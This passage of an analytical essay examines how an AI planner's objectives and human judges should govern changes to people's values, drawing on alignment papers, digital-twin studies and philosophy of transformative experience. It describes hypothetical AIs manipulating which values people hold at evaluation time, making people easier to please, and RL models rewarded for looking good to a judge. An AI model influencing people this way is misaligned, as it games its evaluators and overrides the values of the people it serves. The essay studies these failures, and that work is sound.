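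| Privileged reward | One self chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become, each with a veto | Leave alone | Leave alone |

In Derek's entry for final reward, the AI keeps him writing until the last step and then stops encouraging him, so he becomes the ambitious Derek again, who looks back on all those miserable years and approves. A planner scored by the person at the end can therefore do well by choosing which values that person holds at that point, without making anyone content with their life.

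The natural-shifts objective is meant to avoid lock-in by letting the values used for scoring change as they would without the AI. But a person's natural development may go badly, and then the AI serves the values that result. The objective doesn't help Derek either, since he would have stayed ambitious without the AI. Privileged reward covers proposals such as Yudkowsky's. It works well if the chosen self has good values, but somebody still has to choose that self.

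Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD lead the AI to leave both men alone. This is less impressive than it looks, because in most of the paper's examples those two objectives lead it to leave everybody alone. In one of these examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energised she does, even for times when she is tired. Her case has the same actions, scores and transitions as Bob's, yet many people who think the AI should leave Bob alone would like it to nudge Diana.

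If they are right about both, no general formula will work, because any formula that uses only the mathematics must treat Bob and Diana alike. Carroll and colleagues concede that the problem arises partly because the model leaves things out. A complete description might record that conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy, and the two cases would then no longer match. But they doubt that anyone could write such descriptions for every setting in which an AI might influence people. Scoring by initial reward leaves Diana inactive. That error seems tolerable if the alternative is a planner free to decide which of her selves is better, but it would recur with every treatment, course of study or friendship that people are glad of only afterwards.

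### Giving every possible self a veto

ParetoUD is the paper's own attempt to permit good influence without having to define it first. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every self the person could become, under any policy open to the AI, expects that policy to be at least as good as the AI doing nothing. The AI picks a Pareto-optimal policy from those that meet this condition, counting each possible self as a separate person.

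Each self compares the policy with inaction using only its own scores, so the rule doesn't require comparing scores between selves. The initial self also has a veto, so any policy that passes is at least as good as doing nothing by the initial values. The rule therefore amounts to a loose form of up-front approval in which many other selves must also approve.

For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could talk Taylor into either. The Taylor who cooks would prefer cooking, the Taylor who teaches would prefer teaching, and the undecided Taylor would be happy with either. All three think staying stuck is the worst outcome. The rule allows either career but rules out doing nothing, which is not Pareto-optimal. It doesn't determine which career to choose, but that hardly matters here.

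Cases that suit the rule as well as Taylor's are probably rare. Natural Bob vetoes conspiracy theories, so only inaction passes for him. Derek's unhappy self vetoes poetry. Tired Diana vetoes the nudges, though energised Diana would welcome them. Inaction always satisfies the condition because it is no worse than itself, so the rule always permits at least one policy, though often only that one.

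The list of judges also includes people who will never exist. Suppose the planner in the imaginary city could turn the residents into fanatics who despise memory drugs, but its plan goes no further than the drug. The fanatics still get a veto, because some policy could produce them. A more capable planner could produce more possible selves, so any plan it makes faces more vetoes. The rule is therefore strictest for the planners with the most to offer, which may be prudent but makes it a poor basis for a thirty-year programme.

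Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is conservative. If no action available to a system is unambiguously good, they suggest asking whether anyone should build it. They conclude that designers must choose between adding value only where every self agrees, which favours inaction, and making contestable judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### Endorsement from the end of the path

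Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take the second option. They regard influence on people's preferences as normal and unavoidable, and want to govern it. They also object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations, because inaction always qualifies. This objection is slightly too strong, since Taylor's case shows that inaction can qualify and still lose to a better option, but it seems fair as a prediction about most real cases.

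In their framework, a system tries to improve its estimate of a person's true well-being over the whole path, subject to five constraints. The one that differs most from up-front approval is *reflective endorsement*, which requires the person's dissatisfaction with the path, judged by the preferences they hold at its end, to stay below a set tolerance. Dissatisfaction is high if the person, looking back, would have preferred some readily available alternative. The framework uses these later preferences because an earlier judgement may favour things people come to regret, or rule out things they would eventually be glad of.

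This would protect Derek if the assessment came while he was still an unhappy poet. By itself it does nothing for Bob, who ends up a contented conspiracy theorist, and it would let through the contented residents of year thirty. So a great deal depends on the other four constraints:

- **Inner coherence** limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values.
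- **Bounded influence** limits how far the system may move people's preferences from where they would have gone under some baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity** forbids the system to increase factual error in the beliefs that people's preferences rest on.
- **Empowerment** requires the system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

Epistemic integrity looks like the best protection for Bob, if the conspiracy theories are false and someone can show that they are. It would protect the city less, because a treatment can weaken grief without giving anyone false beliefs.

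Bounded influence is the constraint most directly relevant to gradual drift. At each moment, it measures the distance between the preferences people are expected to have under the system's policy and those they would have had under the baseline. It limits both the sum of these distances and each distance separately. In the ten-stage example, if values would otherwise have stayed where they were, the distances are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, with a sum of 55. As written, the limit on each distance caps how far people can be from the baseline at any time, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a cap on the speed of change. If that limit were 2, it would stop the drift at the third stage, even though no single stage moves anyone by more than 1. This makes it better than a cap on speed for blocking a planner that works in small steps.

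However, the limit on distance applies equally in every direction, so it would stop the residents from becoming much kinder just as firmly as it would stop them from becoming indifferent to their children. An initial judge can tell these changes apart, but the framework has none. Its only criteria are how far people have moved and whether they mind afterwards.

Derek's case also shows a weakness of assessing the path only at its final moment. If a system let him stop writing just before the assessment, the judge would be ambitious Derek, who has no complaints. Kanwal and Tran note that their endorsement depends on when the assessment takes place, and mention requiring endorsement over a period instead. That would make the assessment harder to manipulate, because the system would have to keep Derek ambitious for longer.

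The framework is a sketch and has not been tested in experiments. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure dissatisfaction and distance, how strict the tolerances should be and what to use as the baseline. They say these are partly moral choices. They suggest that a teaching system might use a human tutor as its baseline instead of no intervention. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences already reflect something harmful, such as addiction or discrimination. Bob's second column shows the same problem, since how things would have gone is a poor standard if they would have gone badly.

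### How often to look

All of these objectives produce one total for the path, and a good total can hide a bad stretch. In *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) offer a way of scoring paths that makes the timing explicit. Their scheme measures how well each stakeholder has fared so far, specifies the points at which to measure this, and combines the results, for instance by treating each person at each point as a separate individual.

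Long-term evaluation counts only how everyone stands at the end. Periodic evaluation takes place at regular intervals, which suits a task like delivering goods to a group of people, where somebody will always seem neglected halfway through a round. Anytime evaluation takes place after every action, which may make a high score difficult or impossible to get.

An initial judge could use any of these. The residents of year zero might insist that nobody be badly off, by year-zero standards, at any five-yearly check. This would rule out the version of the programme in which the unenhanced lose their work around year twelve. If the people at each check instead scored themselves by the values they held at the time, the planner would again gain from making them easy to please. Klassen and colleagues notice a version of this risk for groups, where an AI could have a reason to make people more alike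 because less varied preferences may be easier to satisfy.

### What the AI would have to know

Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows how every possible self would score everything and how each action would change the person. Real systems would have to learn both. Carroll and colleagues suggest gathering scores from many people in many different cognitive states, on the assumption that two people in the same state would score things the same way. This might work for states that people already occupy, such as being tired or believing in conspiracies. But nobody has yet lived in year thirty of the enhancement programme, so nobody can provide scores for it.

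Initial reward needs less of this information than most alternatives. The planner still has to forecast how people will change, because their behaviour determines where the path leads. But it needs scores only from the people who exist before the first stage, the one group it can consult.

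## Who gives the approval

A planner can put the plan to a vote of the people of year zero, show it to one trusted person among them, or use a computer model to predict what they would say without asking them. All of these methods are meant to apply the initial values, but the judge sees different things in each and can fail in different ways.

### A vote by the people affected

In the simplest arrangement, the residents read the plan and vote yes or no, much as stakeholders do in the last step of davidad's architecture. A vote leaves the decision with the people whose lives and values are at stake.

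Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, thought direct voting was a bad idea, at least at first, because people's decisions often fail to match what they want. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and has to pick one of two boxes. He guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his decision is A while his *volition*, what he would choose if he knew more, is B. A resident makes the same kind of mistake if she votes for the enhancement programme because she wrongly expects parents in year thirty to feel as she does about her son. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI act on people's volitions first, and that direct voting take over once people know enough for their decisions to match their volitions. That doesn't help with up-front approval, which needs the vote at the start, when people know least.

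A majority vote also doesn't account for how much people care. Suppose 60 of 100 residents would gain 1 point each from the programme and the other 40 would lose 10 each. The programme would pass, although the gains total 60 points and the losses 400 (if a point means the same for everybody). In Yudkowsky's scheme, a strong and settled preference of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and muddled one of 60%. A ballot could ask people how strongly they feel, but they would then have a reason to exaggerate.

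Some residents can't vote. A child who is two in year zero will spend more of her life in the programme than most of the people who approve it. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal on the explanatory website Arbital, would count young children and uncontacted tribes, partly because they will be present in the future. Somebody has to work out what they would say, so even a referendum may need people to answer for them.

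### One reader with an off switch

Yudkowsky also considered having one person give the approval. Before starting an AI that acts on humanity's extrapolated volition, the programmers might appoint a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness. The judge would look at the extrapolated final outcome and answer only yes or no, without being able to ask for changes. The AI could not start without a yes.

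The judge in this design sees an outcome, not a staged plan, so would miss the difference between the two versions of the city that look identical by year thirty. Showing the judge the path too would be a small change. The restriction to one bit matters more, because it stops the judge from personally designing the future. Repeated vetoes would restore some of that power, because if the programmers try again after each refusal, the judge can choose among several outcomes. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, or log₂ 3 (roughly 1.6) bits of influence. Sixteen attempts would give 4 bits, and he would call such a search gerrymandering if its purpose was to find an outcome that suited one person especially well.

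Arbital suggests a stricter version, in which the programmers learn nothing from a refusal except that the answer was no. If they learned what the AI was going to do, they would be tempted to override the refusal, and the simulated future might contain material that could hack the mind of anyone who looks. The judge might, for example, sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no. The explosives would stop the judge from talking, but they would also give the judge a strong reason to say yes.

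Yudkowsky was not sure that anyone should look at the future in advance. He expected something in any good future to horrify present people, as the America of 2000 would have horrified most Americans of 1800. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who look and are appalled to find no glorious deaths in combat. But if the Greeks refuse on principle to look, and they have made a mistake in designing the AI, it may turn their world into paperclips. A tolerant judge could probably tell paperclips from a peaceful Greece. The cases in between are harder. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI follows the wishes of infants so literally that they never grow into ordinary humans, and the Last Judge has to weigh their parents' grief against sophisticated philosophical reasons for letting it happen.

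*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a later criticism, argues that an off switch does not remove the need to get the AI's aim right. It discusses a judge who has also been extrapolated, which Yudkowsky's original description does not require. Some of its objections are practical. The switch could fail, or reckless people could remove it. Careful people racing a dangerous rival might disable it after several refusals, reasonably assuming it was broken.

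Its more interesting objection is that the judge and the AI may contain the same mistake. Suppose the designers extrapolate a man called Steve while misunderstanding what a human mind is. They get a very clever entity that is not really Steve. It knows this, feels that it has no right to veto anything humans have started, and approves whatever it sees. Giving the real Steve a switch as well would not help, because he shares the designers' misunderstanding. He would not have joined the project otherwise.

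Requiring the extrapolated judge to endorse the procedure that produced it is an unreliable precaution, because it favours minds that approve of any procedure leading to themselves and rejects a judge who has noticed a flaw in the method. If the AI's goal depends on the same flawed method, the requirement excludes the judge who would have said no.

Steve's case is contrived, but judges built with the same ideas as the plan will probably tend to miss the same errors. This applies less to a living judge, who doesn't depend on the extrapolation and would recognise a world of paperclips. The criticism itself compares the off switch to a seatbelt, which is worth having unless the driver believes it makes every crash harmless.

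### Predicting the objection

A forecast check, like the one a commenter proposed under Armstrong's post, doesn't need a human reader. The AI predicts whether the person as they are now would object to where a first change of values leads, and doesn't make the change if they would.

In the earlier example with two treatments, the AI would withhold the implant because the implant leads people to accept weaker grief as well. The AI could safely offer the implant if it committed to never offering the second treatment. Its forecast is odd because it depends partly on what the AI itself intends to do.

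The commenter admitted that a committed racist would never improve under this check, and thought the same problem arose with the devoutly religious. As a compromise, the commenter suggested capping the number of changes between a person and their extrapolated self at "two or three". The AI could then take people somewhat beyond what they would accept today, but not as far as anything horrifying. The person could later raise or lower the cap if their extrapolated self under the current cap agreed.

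For the seven selves, a cap of two allows change only as far as equal concern for all sentient creatures, and a cap of three as far as concern for all living things. Both stop well short of destroying life to protect rocks. In the ten-stage drift example, either cap keeps the loss, measured by the initial values, to 3 or less instead of 80.

A cap on the number of steps does not limit their size. If the planner covers the same ten units in six larger stages, people at each stage will still accept the next one, and the first three stages take them 5 units from where they began. The total is then 10 − 25 = −15. Raising the cap later is also a problem, because a self who has already changed would help decide how much further to go.

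### An argument between the first self and the last

Perhaps the racist refuses only because he has not heard the case against racism. Another commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that the AI simulate an argument between the first self and the seventh. If the seventh convinces the first, the seventh's values count as the racist's volition, whatever the real person thinks of them. If the fourth self could convince the first but the seventh could not, the AI goes only as far along the path as the first self can be persuaded to go.

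Someone asked whether convincing him by hypnosis would count, since the seventh self might consider hypnosis a perfectly ethical and efficient way to communicate with lesser beings. The reply was to forbid any method that the other side would regard as brainwashing or unfair manipulation if it knew all the facts, and to have the system correct false statements of fact. But then somebody has to decide which facts are morally relevant, and an AI that could do that would not need to extrapolate anyone's values. Another suggestion was a text-only channel limited to if-then statements with probabilities attached. Its proposer was unsure whether this would keep out brainwashing or how many racists it would convert. One participant was willing to accept that some racists may have no non-racist volition to find.

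An argument that changes the first self's values is itself a first stage of change, and the planner may be able to choose the order of the arguments. A third commenter's version partly addresses this by requiring each later self to argue his case to the first before the process continues. The AI never deletes the first self, because he is the only basis for keeping the series coherent. The AI could also start every hearing with a fresh copy of the first self, so that one hearing does not make him easier to persuade at the next. But he might need the earlier arguments to understand the later ones.

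Yudkowsky's rule for humans who want to help each other was that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement settles the matter. With the simulated argument, the agreement of a Fred who exists only inside the AI can settle it the other way, even while the real Fred is still objecting.

### A saved copy as the judge

A program, unlike a person, can be copied and stored. *Consent-Based RL*, an informal proposal from April 2026, uses this to keep a judge that never changes. It concerns an AI model's values, not people's, so it is only an analogy for the enhancement programme.

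Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by letting it try things and strengthening whatever earns a reward. A delivery robot might find that it arrives sooner by cutting across the pavement and running over pedestrians, and ordinary training would reinforce this. Under the proposal, a copy of the model saved before this training (a checkpoint) first reads the record of each attempt, and the developers train only on the records it approves. Copies saved later also judge the records. If they disagree with the first copy, a human examines the record and looks for what changed between the copies.

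Like an initial judge, the saved copy has fixed values, but it judges one attempt at a time and never the full course of training. In the drift example, such a judge would accept the first stage and refuse the second, which is better than refusing all ten stages together.

However, a saved copy does not learn. Suppose the robot hits a cardboard box, and the newer model has learned that there is a person inside. The original has not learned this, so it approves. A later copy will object only if the developers happened to save it after the model learned about the person and before training taught it to approve of the hit. The proposal predicts that a well-aligned model would still regard the behaviour as wrong, like a smoker who disapproves of smoking. It also suggests training the saved copy to predict what happens in the environment, in the hope that it learns the new concepts without the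 new habits. It reports no experiments on either idea. One commenter added that the trained model is rewarded for producing whatever looks good to the judge, a problem discussed in a later section.

### How well a model can stand in for a person

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so a stand-in for a resident has to be a model built from what that resident has said and done. The forecast check and the simulated argument also depend on such a model.

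The most encouraging results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). Its current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in 2026. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and they also filled in surveys. The team then gave the model this material and asked it to answer as each person would on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

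| Who or what predicts the person's answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| AI model given only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| AI model given the interview | 69.4% |
| AI model given the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Smaller AI model, also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

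With the interview and surveys, the model gets about two-thirds of the way from the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer to the accuracy with which people repeat their own answers. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the study's original headline figure, 85%, meant 85% of the rate at which people repeat their own answers, and that it covers questionnaires and tasks, not how someone behaves over time. People often misquote it as the rate at which the model agrees with the person. Measured against people's own consistency, the current model would score 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer would already score 75%.

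The extra material did not help with economic games, in which people decide how far to trust or share with others for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and using people's own earlier choices as predictions gave 0.21.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reach a much less favourable conclusion from four other datasets. They compared AI stand-ins with a baseline that predicts the average human answer to each question for everyone. The baseline scored higher in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. One dataset, Twin-2K-500, contains more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that its stand-ins were 71.7% accurate, or about 87.7% of people's consistency with themselves. In Ahn and colleagues'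 reconstruction of the test, the stand-ins reached 89.0% of that consistency, but the average answer reached 92.6%.

They then subtracted the average answer to each question, leaving how each person differed from the average. In Twin-2K-500, about 61% of this remaining variation was stable when people answered again around four weeks later. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions. For example, someone may like jazz more than most people do, but coriander less. The AI model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, whereas the person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. Most of it was still unrecovered when they used longer descriptions of the person, or when they used other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

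Other studies have similar findings. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), whose data Ahn and colleagues reuse, found an average correlation of only 0.20 between stand-ins and the people they represent. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models had low average errors on personality questionnaires while giving answers close to what people in general would say.

The two sets of results may conflict less than they appear to, because a stand-in seems to work when its records contain something related to the question. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. The model in Twin-2K-500 did far better on ten questions about people's support for policies than on the other 29, where it recovered almost nothing specific to the person.

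Up-front approval requires answers about things that nobody's records cover. Training the model on more human answers doesn't seem to solve this. In one of Ahn and colleagues' comparisons, a model trained on 170 social science studies explained 7.57% of the individual variation in them, but only 0.73% in 40 studies outside its training. A model without that training explained 1.77% in the same 40. If the planner asks a resident's stand-in about thirty years of shared thought, the answer will probably resemble the model's prediction for residents in general.

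This might be tolerable for estimating how a referendum would go, but it is no use if each resident is supposed to have a veto. Even for a referendum, the stand-ins' answers varied only about half to two-thirds as much as the human ones in three of the four datasets, so they would tend to miss strong dissenters. In all four datasets, the simpler method of asking some real people and assuming everyone else gave the average answer worked better than modelling each person separately.

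### Asking the same person twice

These scores all treat the answer someone gives on a particular day as the correct one. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how stable moral answers are. In each session, participants read 60 descriptions of two kidney patients and each time chose who should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as their number of dependants, past violent crimes and years on the waiting list. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details reordered so that people would not recognise the repeats. The five sessions ran over up to two weeks, and the analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three of them.

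On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The team also fitted a simple model of each person's priorities to each session. The further apart two sessions were, the more their models differed, though this effect was modest. AI models trained to predict the choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people who were stable in both.

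A large referendum could still reach the right result even if voters sometimes gave the wrong answer. If 60% of residents really favour a plan and every resident gives the opposite answer one time in five, the expected vote in favour is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%, and the plan still passes. A Last Judge with the same error rate would give the wrong yes-or-no answer one time in five. Asking the judge on three separate days and taking the majority answer would reduce this to about one in ten, if the errors were independent.

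But averaging makes sense only if the changes are noise. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have been working out what they really thought, in which case their last answers would be better evidence of their values than an average. Researchers could not tell which from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also collecting people's reasons. Their participants were laypeople judging hypothetical patients over a matter of days, so the figures may not carry over to a thirty-year plan for people's own lives. But such a plan involves many more trade-offs than a choice between two patients, and trade-offs were what made people's answers unstable.

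## Judging an endpoint that cannot yet be understood

A judge who always gives the same answer can still be wrong about year thirty. Suppose Mara, who has a two-year-old son, reads the whole enhancement programme in year zero and rejects it, and later residents would call her refusal a mistake. Any of three obstacles could explain why she refused.

Mara may lack facts. If she believes that the implant causes dementia in one user in ten, and the real figure is one in a million, somebody can show her the trial data. More explanation solves this problem, provided she trusts the source.

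Mara may lack the relevant experience. She could know every figure in the plan and still have no idea what it is like to follow another person's reasoning directly. She might imagine it as a crowded party that never ends. Explanation helps less with this than with missing facts, and philosophers disagree about how much less.

Or Mara may not share the values of the people at the endpoint. She thinks a mother should care more about her own son than about a stranger's, while most residents of year thirty think this is an error. No fact about the programme settles this disagreement. If a long enough explanation changed her mind, it would have changed her initial values instead of informing them. The planner could defeat the procedure by persuading her in this way.

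In working notes on changes of value, Brewer adds a case between facts and values. People sometimes care about something and later learn that they were confused about what it includes. Mara might say that she values closeness to her family, and then realise that she mostly means knowing what they feel, which the implant would improve. Explanation can also help clear up this kind of confusion, although an observer would find it hard to tell the clarification from a change of values.

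Brewer thinks moral progress so far has been good, but would hesitate to wave a wand and become the person who holds the later values. The hesitation is sensible because, as the notes explain, someone can believe that changes of value usually turn out well without believing that they should submit to a particular process. Mara can therefore expect such changes to turn out well in general without believing that she should submit to the programme.

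The obstacles are hard to remove one at a time. A month with the implant would give Mara the experience she lacks, but it might also change what she cares about. If it did, she would no longer be judging by quite the same values as before.

### Paul's argument from new experience

In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, a summary of her 2014 book, Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers someone a single chance to become a vampire. The person has toured the castles and talked to many vampires, who all recommend it. A friend who accepted earlier says the blood put him off at first, but he is now very happy, and only a vampire can understand why.

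Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without it, namely what it is like, and also changes their core preferences. Her main real example is having a first child. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally between two futures, a person needs to know how likely each outcome is and how much they value it.
2. When people choose how to live, much of an outcome's value depends on what it is like to live that way.
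3. Nobody can know what a transformative experience is like before having it.
4. So the person cannot work out the value of that outcome, and the standard method of choosing lacks one of its inputs.
5. The experience will also change what the person cares about, so even a correct value by their present preferences might not be the one they will hold afterwards.

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), Paul argues against the ordinary way of deciding whether to have children, which is to imagine parenthood and go by how it seems. Her argument applies equally to people who decide this way to remain childless. This matters for up-front approval, which treats refusal as the default. If Paul is right, Mara, who refuses because she pictures an endless party, has no better basis for her choice than a neighbour who accepts because he pictures being permanently in love. By refusing,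 Mara at least keeps a life she knows something about, though that life will also drift over thirty years.

Testimony from people who have already changed doesn't solve the problem. Vampires have a reputation for manipulation, as Paul points out, and Dracula's kiss may have twisted their desires. Even if a planner honestly forecasts that the residents of year thirty will be glad they took part, the process may have twisted their desires too.

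Several philosophers deny that people are so ignorant of new experiences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes their main replies. Harman suggests someone who brought up a much younger sibling already has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Kind thinks someone with a good imagination can start from an evening of babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood. Experiments by Zimmerman and Ullman suggest that people reason about unfamiliar things in roughly this way. For example, someone who has never tried a yellow grape can make an informed guess about it from green and red ones.

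Paul answers Harman that parenthood will not be transformative for someone who has learned enough from a sibling. This protects her definition but leaves open how many experiences meet it. The replies have most difficulty with extreme cases such as gaining a new sense. An implant that lets people follow each other's reasoning directly is probably closer to a new sense than to a yellow grape.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, accept that people cannot know beforehand what these experiences are like, but deny that this matters much. They argue that the novelty of the experiences poses no special problem for decision theory, and that any remaining difficulty is a familiar one. In their example, everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience, though nobody can describe it. They consider this reason enough to look.

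The example works if looking inside the box doesn't change people's standards. If looking also makes them easier to please, a newcomer can learn very little from their unanimous satisfaction. So the change in values weakens the evidence more than the newness of the experience does.

### Treating one's own future tastes as uncertain

The book manuscript *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) offers a way to choose without knowing what an outcome will be like. Pettigrew had spent more than a decade unsure whether to adopt a child. He treats his uncertainty about how much he would value being a parent like uncertainty about the weather. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella considers two possibilities, rain and no rain, and gives each a probability. Pettigrew likewise divides "I become a parent" into versions that differ in how much he turns out to value it.

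In his example, 30% of parents value being a parent at −12, 60% value it at 3, and 10% value it at 10. If he adopts these figures as his own probabilities, the expected value is

0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8.

If he scores a child-free life at 0 and is sure an application would succeed, he should not apply. The calculation uses only how much people value parenthood, so he never needs to know what being a parent is like.

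Paul objects that someone who decides by statistics about other people is alienated from the decision and hasn't really made it for themselves. Pettigrew replies that he consults the statistics because they are evidence about his own values. He distinguishes this from copying the majority's answer to a moral question, because that answer is not evidence of what he believes.

Another objection comes from the philosopher Sarah Moss, who thinks that people should base decisions on probabilities only if those probabilities amount to knowledge. About 0.7% of all living people will die within a year, but this is a poor estimate of a particular 35-year-old man's risk. Similarly, a would-be parent may belong to a group that finds parenthood much better or worse than average. Pettigrew includes that doubt in the calculation. Suppose he is rather anxious, and thinks there is a 50% chance that anxious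 parents resemble everyone else, which gives parenthood an expected value of −0.8. He thinks it equally likely that 50% of anxious parents value parenthood at −12, 40% at 3 and 10% at 10, which gives an expected value of −3.8. The average of the two is −2.3.

This seems to work for parenthood, because a hesitant person can ask parents who resemble them, but nobody has lived in year thirty. Mara can still assign probabilities to three versions of the endpoint, though she would have to get them from her imagination or from the planner. Small differences in those probabilities could then decide the matter. In Pettigrew's first example, moving a tenth of the probability from −12 to 3 raises the expected value from −0.8 to +0.7, which reverses the decision. His method shows that Mara can choose rationally without the experience, but it doesn't give her the evidence she needs to choose well.

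### Giving weight to past and future selves

Even with a perfect forecast, Mara would have to decide whose values to use. Pettigrew compares a person to a corporation made up of all their past, present and future selves, with the present self as its chief executive. The present self's beliefs supply the probabilities. The value of an outcome is a weighted average,

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ,

where each U is the value that one self gives to the outcome and each α is the weight of that self. Pettigrew suggests that the weight should depend on how closely the other self is connected to the present one. Selves can share memories, beliefs or values, and one may have made sacrifices from which another benefits.

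One of his examples is Aneri, who must choose between working as a conservation officer and joining the police. She prefers conformity only slightly to directing her own work, so conservation suits her better now. She also knows that police work would probably make her value conformity more. Suppose both her present and later selves would score conservation at 6. Her present self scores police work at 3, and her later self, as a police officer, scores it at 7. If w is the weight of the later self, police work scores 3(1 − w) + 7w = 3 + 4w, so Aneri should join the police only if w is above 0.75.

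In these terms, up-front approval sets w to 0. Later people's own scores don't count separately, though the initial values can still include concern for how those people fare. Pettigrew's view does count their scores, but gives them less weight the less those people resemble the present self. This offers some protection against a planner that changes people drastically.

The protection is weaker than it looks, because a planner could make up for the low weight of distant selves by making them more enthusiastic, as it could with real-time reward. If Mara scores the programme at −10, her later self scores it at +20, and both score no programme at 0, the programme passes once the later self's weight, w, exceeds one third. If a treatment raises the later score to +200, the threshold falls to about 5%. The comparison also requires a point to mean the same for both selves. Pettigrew proposes ways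 of matching their scales, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Paul (2022) doubts whether such comparisons are meaningful and objects to treating one's future selves like other people.

Pettigrew shows what is wrong with the argument "you'll be glad you did it". In his example, a cafeteria offers two menus, each with a pill before dessert. The first menu's pill makes people love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and the dessert is sorbet. The second menu's pill makes them hate sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream only slightly less, and the dessert is chocolate ice cream. People who choose the first menu will wish they had chocolate ice cream, while people who choose the second will be relieved they didn't get sorbet. The first menu is still obviously better, because people who choose it get a dessert they love. Whether people prefer the endpoint they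 reach to the alternative is therefore poor evidence of how good it is for them.

That reasoning favours the pill that makes people love what they get. This is harmless for ice cream. But when the pill removes a mother's preference for her own child, Mara may reasonably refuse to count the resulting enjoyment in the pill's favour, and Pettigrew's weights do not determine how much of it she should discount.

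### Learning to value something by trying

Agnes Callard has a different account of how people can rationally pursue values they do not yet hold. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), she considers someone who sets out to appreciate classical music. The student can't yet hear most of what makes the music worthwhile, but she knows her appreciation is defective and wants to improve it. Callard calls the student's reason for studying *proleptic*. It appeals partly to the person as she is now and depends partly on a value she will fully understand only later. Callard calls the process of working towards such a value *aspiration*.

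Callard does not think that people change their lives in a single leap. In a review of Callard's book *Aspiration*, Thomason explains that prospective parents usually imagine parenthood, read about it and spend time with children, in fits and starts. Their decision to go ahead is part of this longer process. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's review of the book, Callard also rejects the idea that someone decides to be changed and the change then unfolds by itself.

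Up-front approval is uncomfortably close to that picture, because the residents decide once and the planner's treatments then change them. Even so, Callard's account could support part of the programme. A resident who already regrets her jealousy, and has tried for years to overcome it, has some grasp of what life without it would be worth, and she could approve the last treatment for that reason. Mara has no such reason, because she has never thought of her partiality as a fault, and a promise that she will later see it as a fault doesn't give her a reason to approve now.

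The account also fits the early stages better than the late ones. A music student learns enough from one year's lessons to choose the next, and she can give up if she was wrong about the music. Leaving each later decision to the people who have reached it would work the same way, but it would let changed values decide. Not everyone finds the account persuasive, even for music. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review of the book, finds it "more baffling than enlightening" and objects that Callard's students respect their pursuits only intellectually and have no desire to engage in them.

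### Many stages, seen all at once

Lack of experience is probably a bigger problem when a plan has several stages. To picture the last treatment, Mara has to imagine weaker grief in someone who already shares other people's thoughts, and she has experienced neither. If she had a 90% chance of judging each stage correctly, given that she was right about the earlier ones, she would have a 73% chance of getting all three right. With ten stages, the chance would be 35%.

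People who live through the stages in order have an easier task than someone who judges the whole path at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of love. Smiling at a new acquaintance doesn't transform anyone, and neither does having coffee or dinner together. But several decades later, someone may find that they could never have imagined the relationship at the start. *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) argues that many transformations happen gradually and cumulatively in this way. Each person on such a path can almost understand the next stage, whereas the initial judge has to understand the endpoint from the beginning. The small steps that make each stage understandable also change the person who judges it, so someone approving the path in advance cannot gain that understanding and remain unchanged.

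Mara can judge some features of a plan without knowing what year thirty feels like. A childless person who has no idea what parenthood is like still knows that they cannot undo it. These features concern the structure of the path, and an outsider can check them, at least in part.

| Feature | What Mara can check in the plan | What she may still miss |
|---|---|---|
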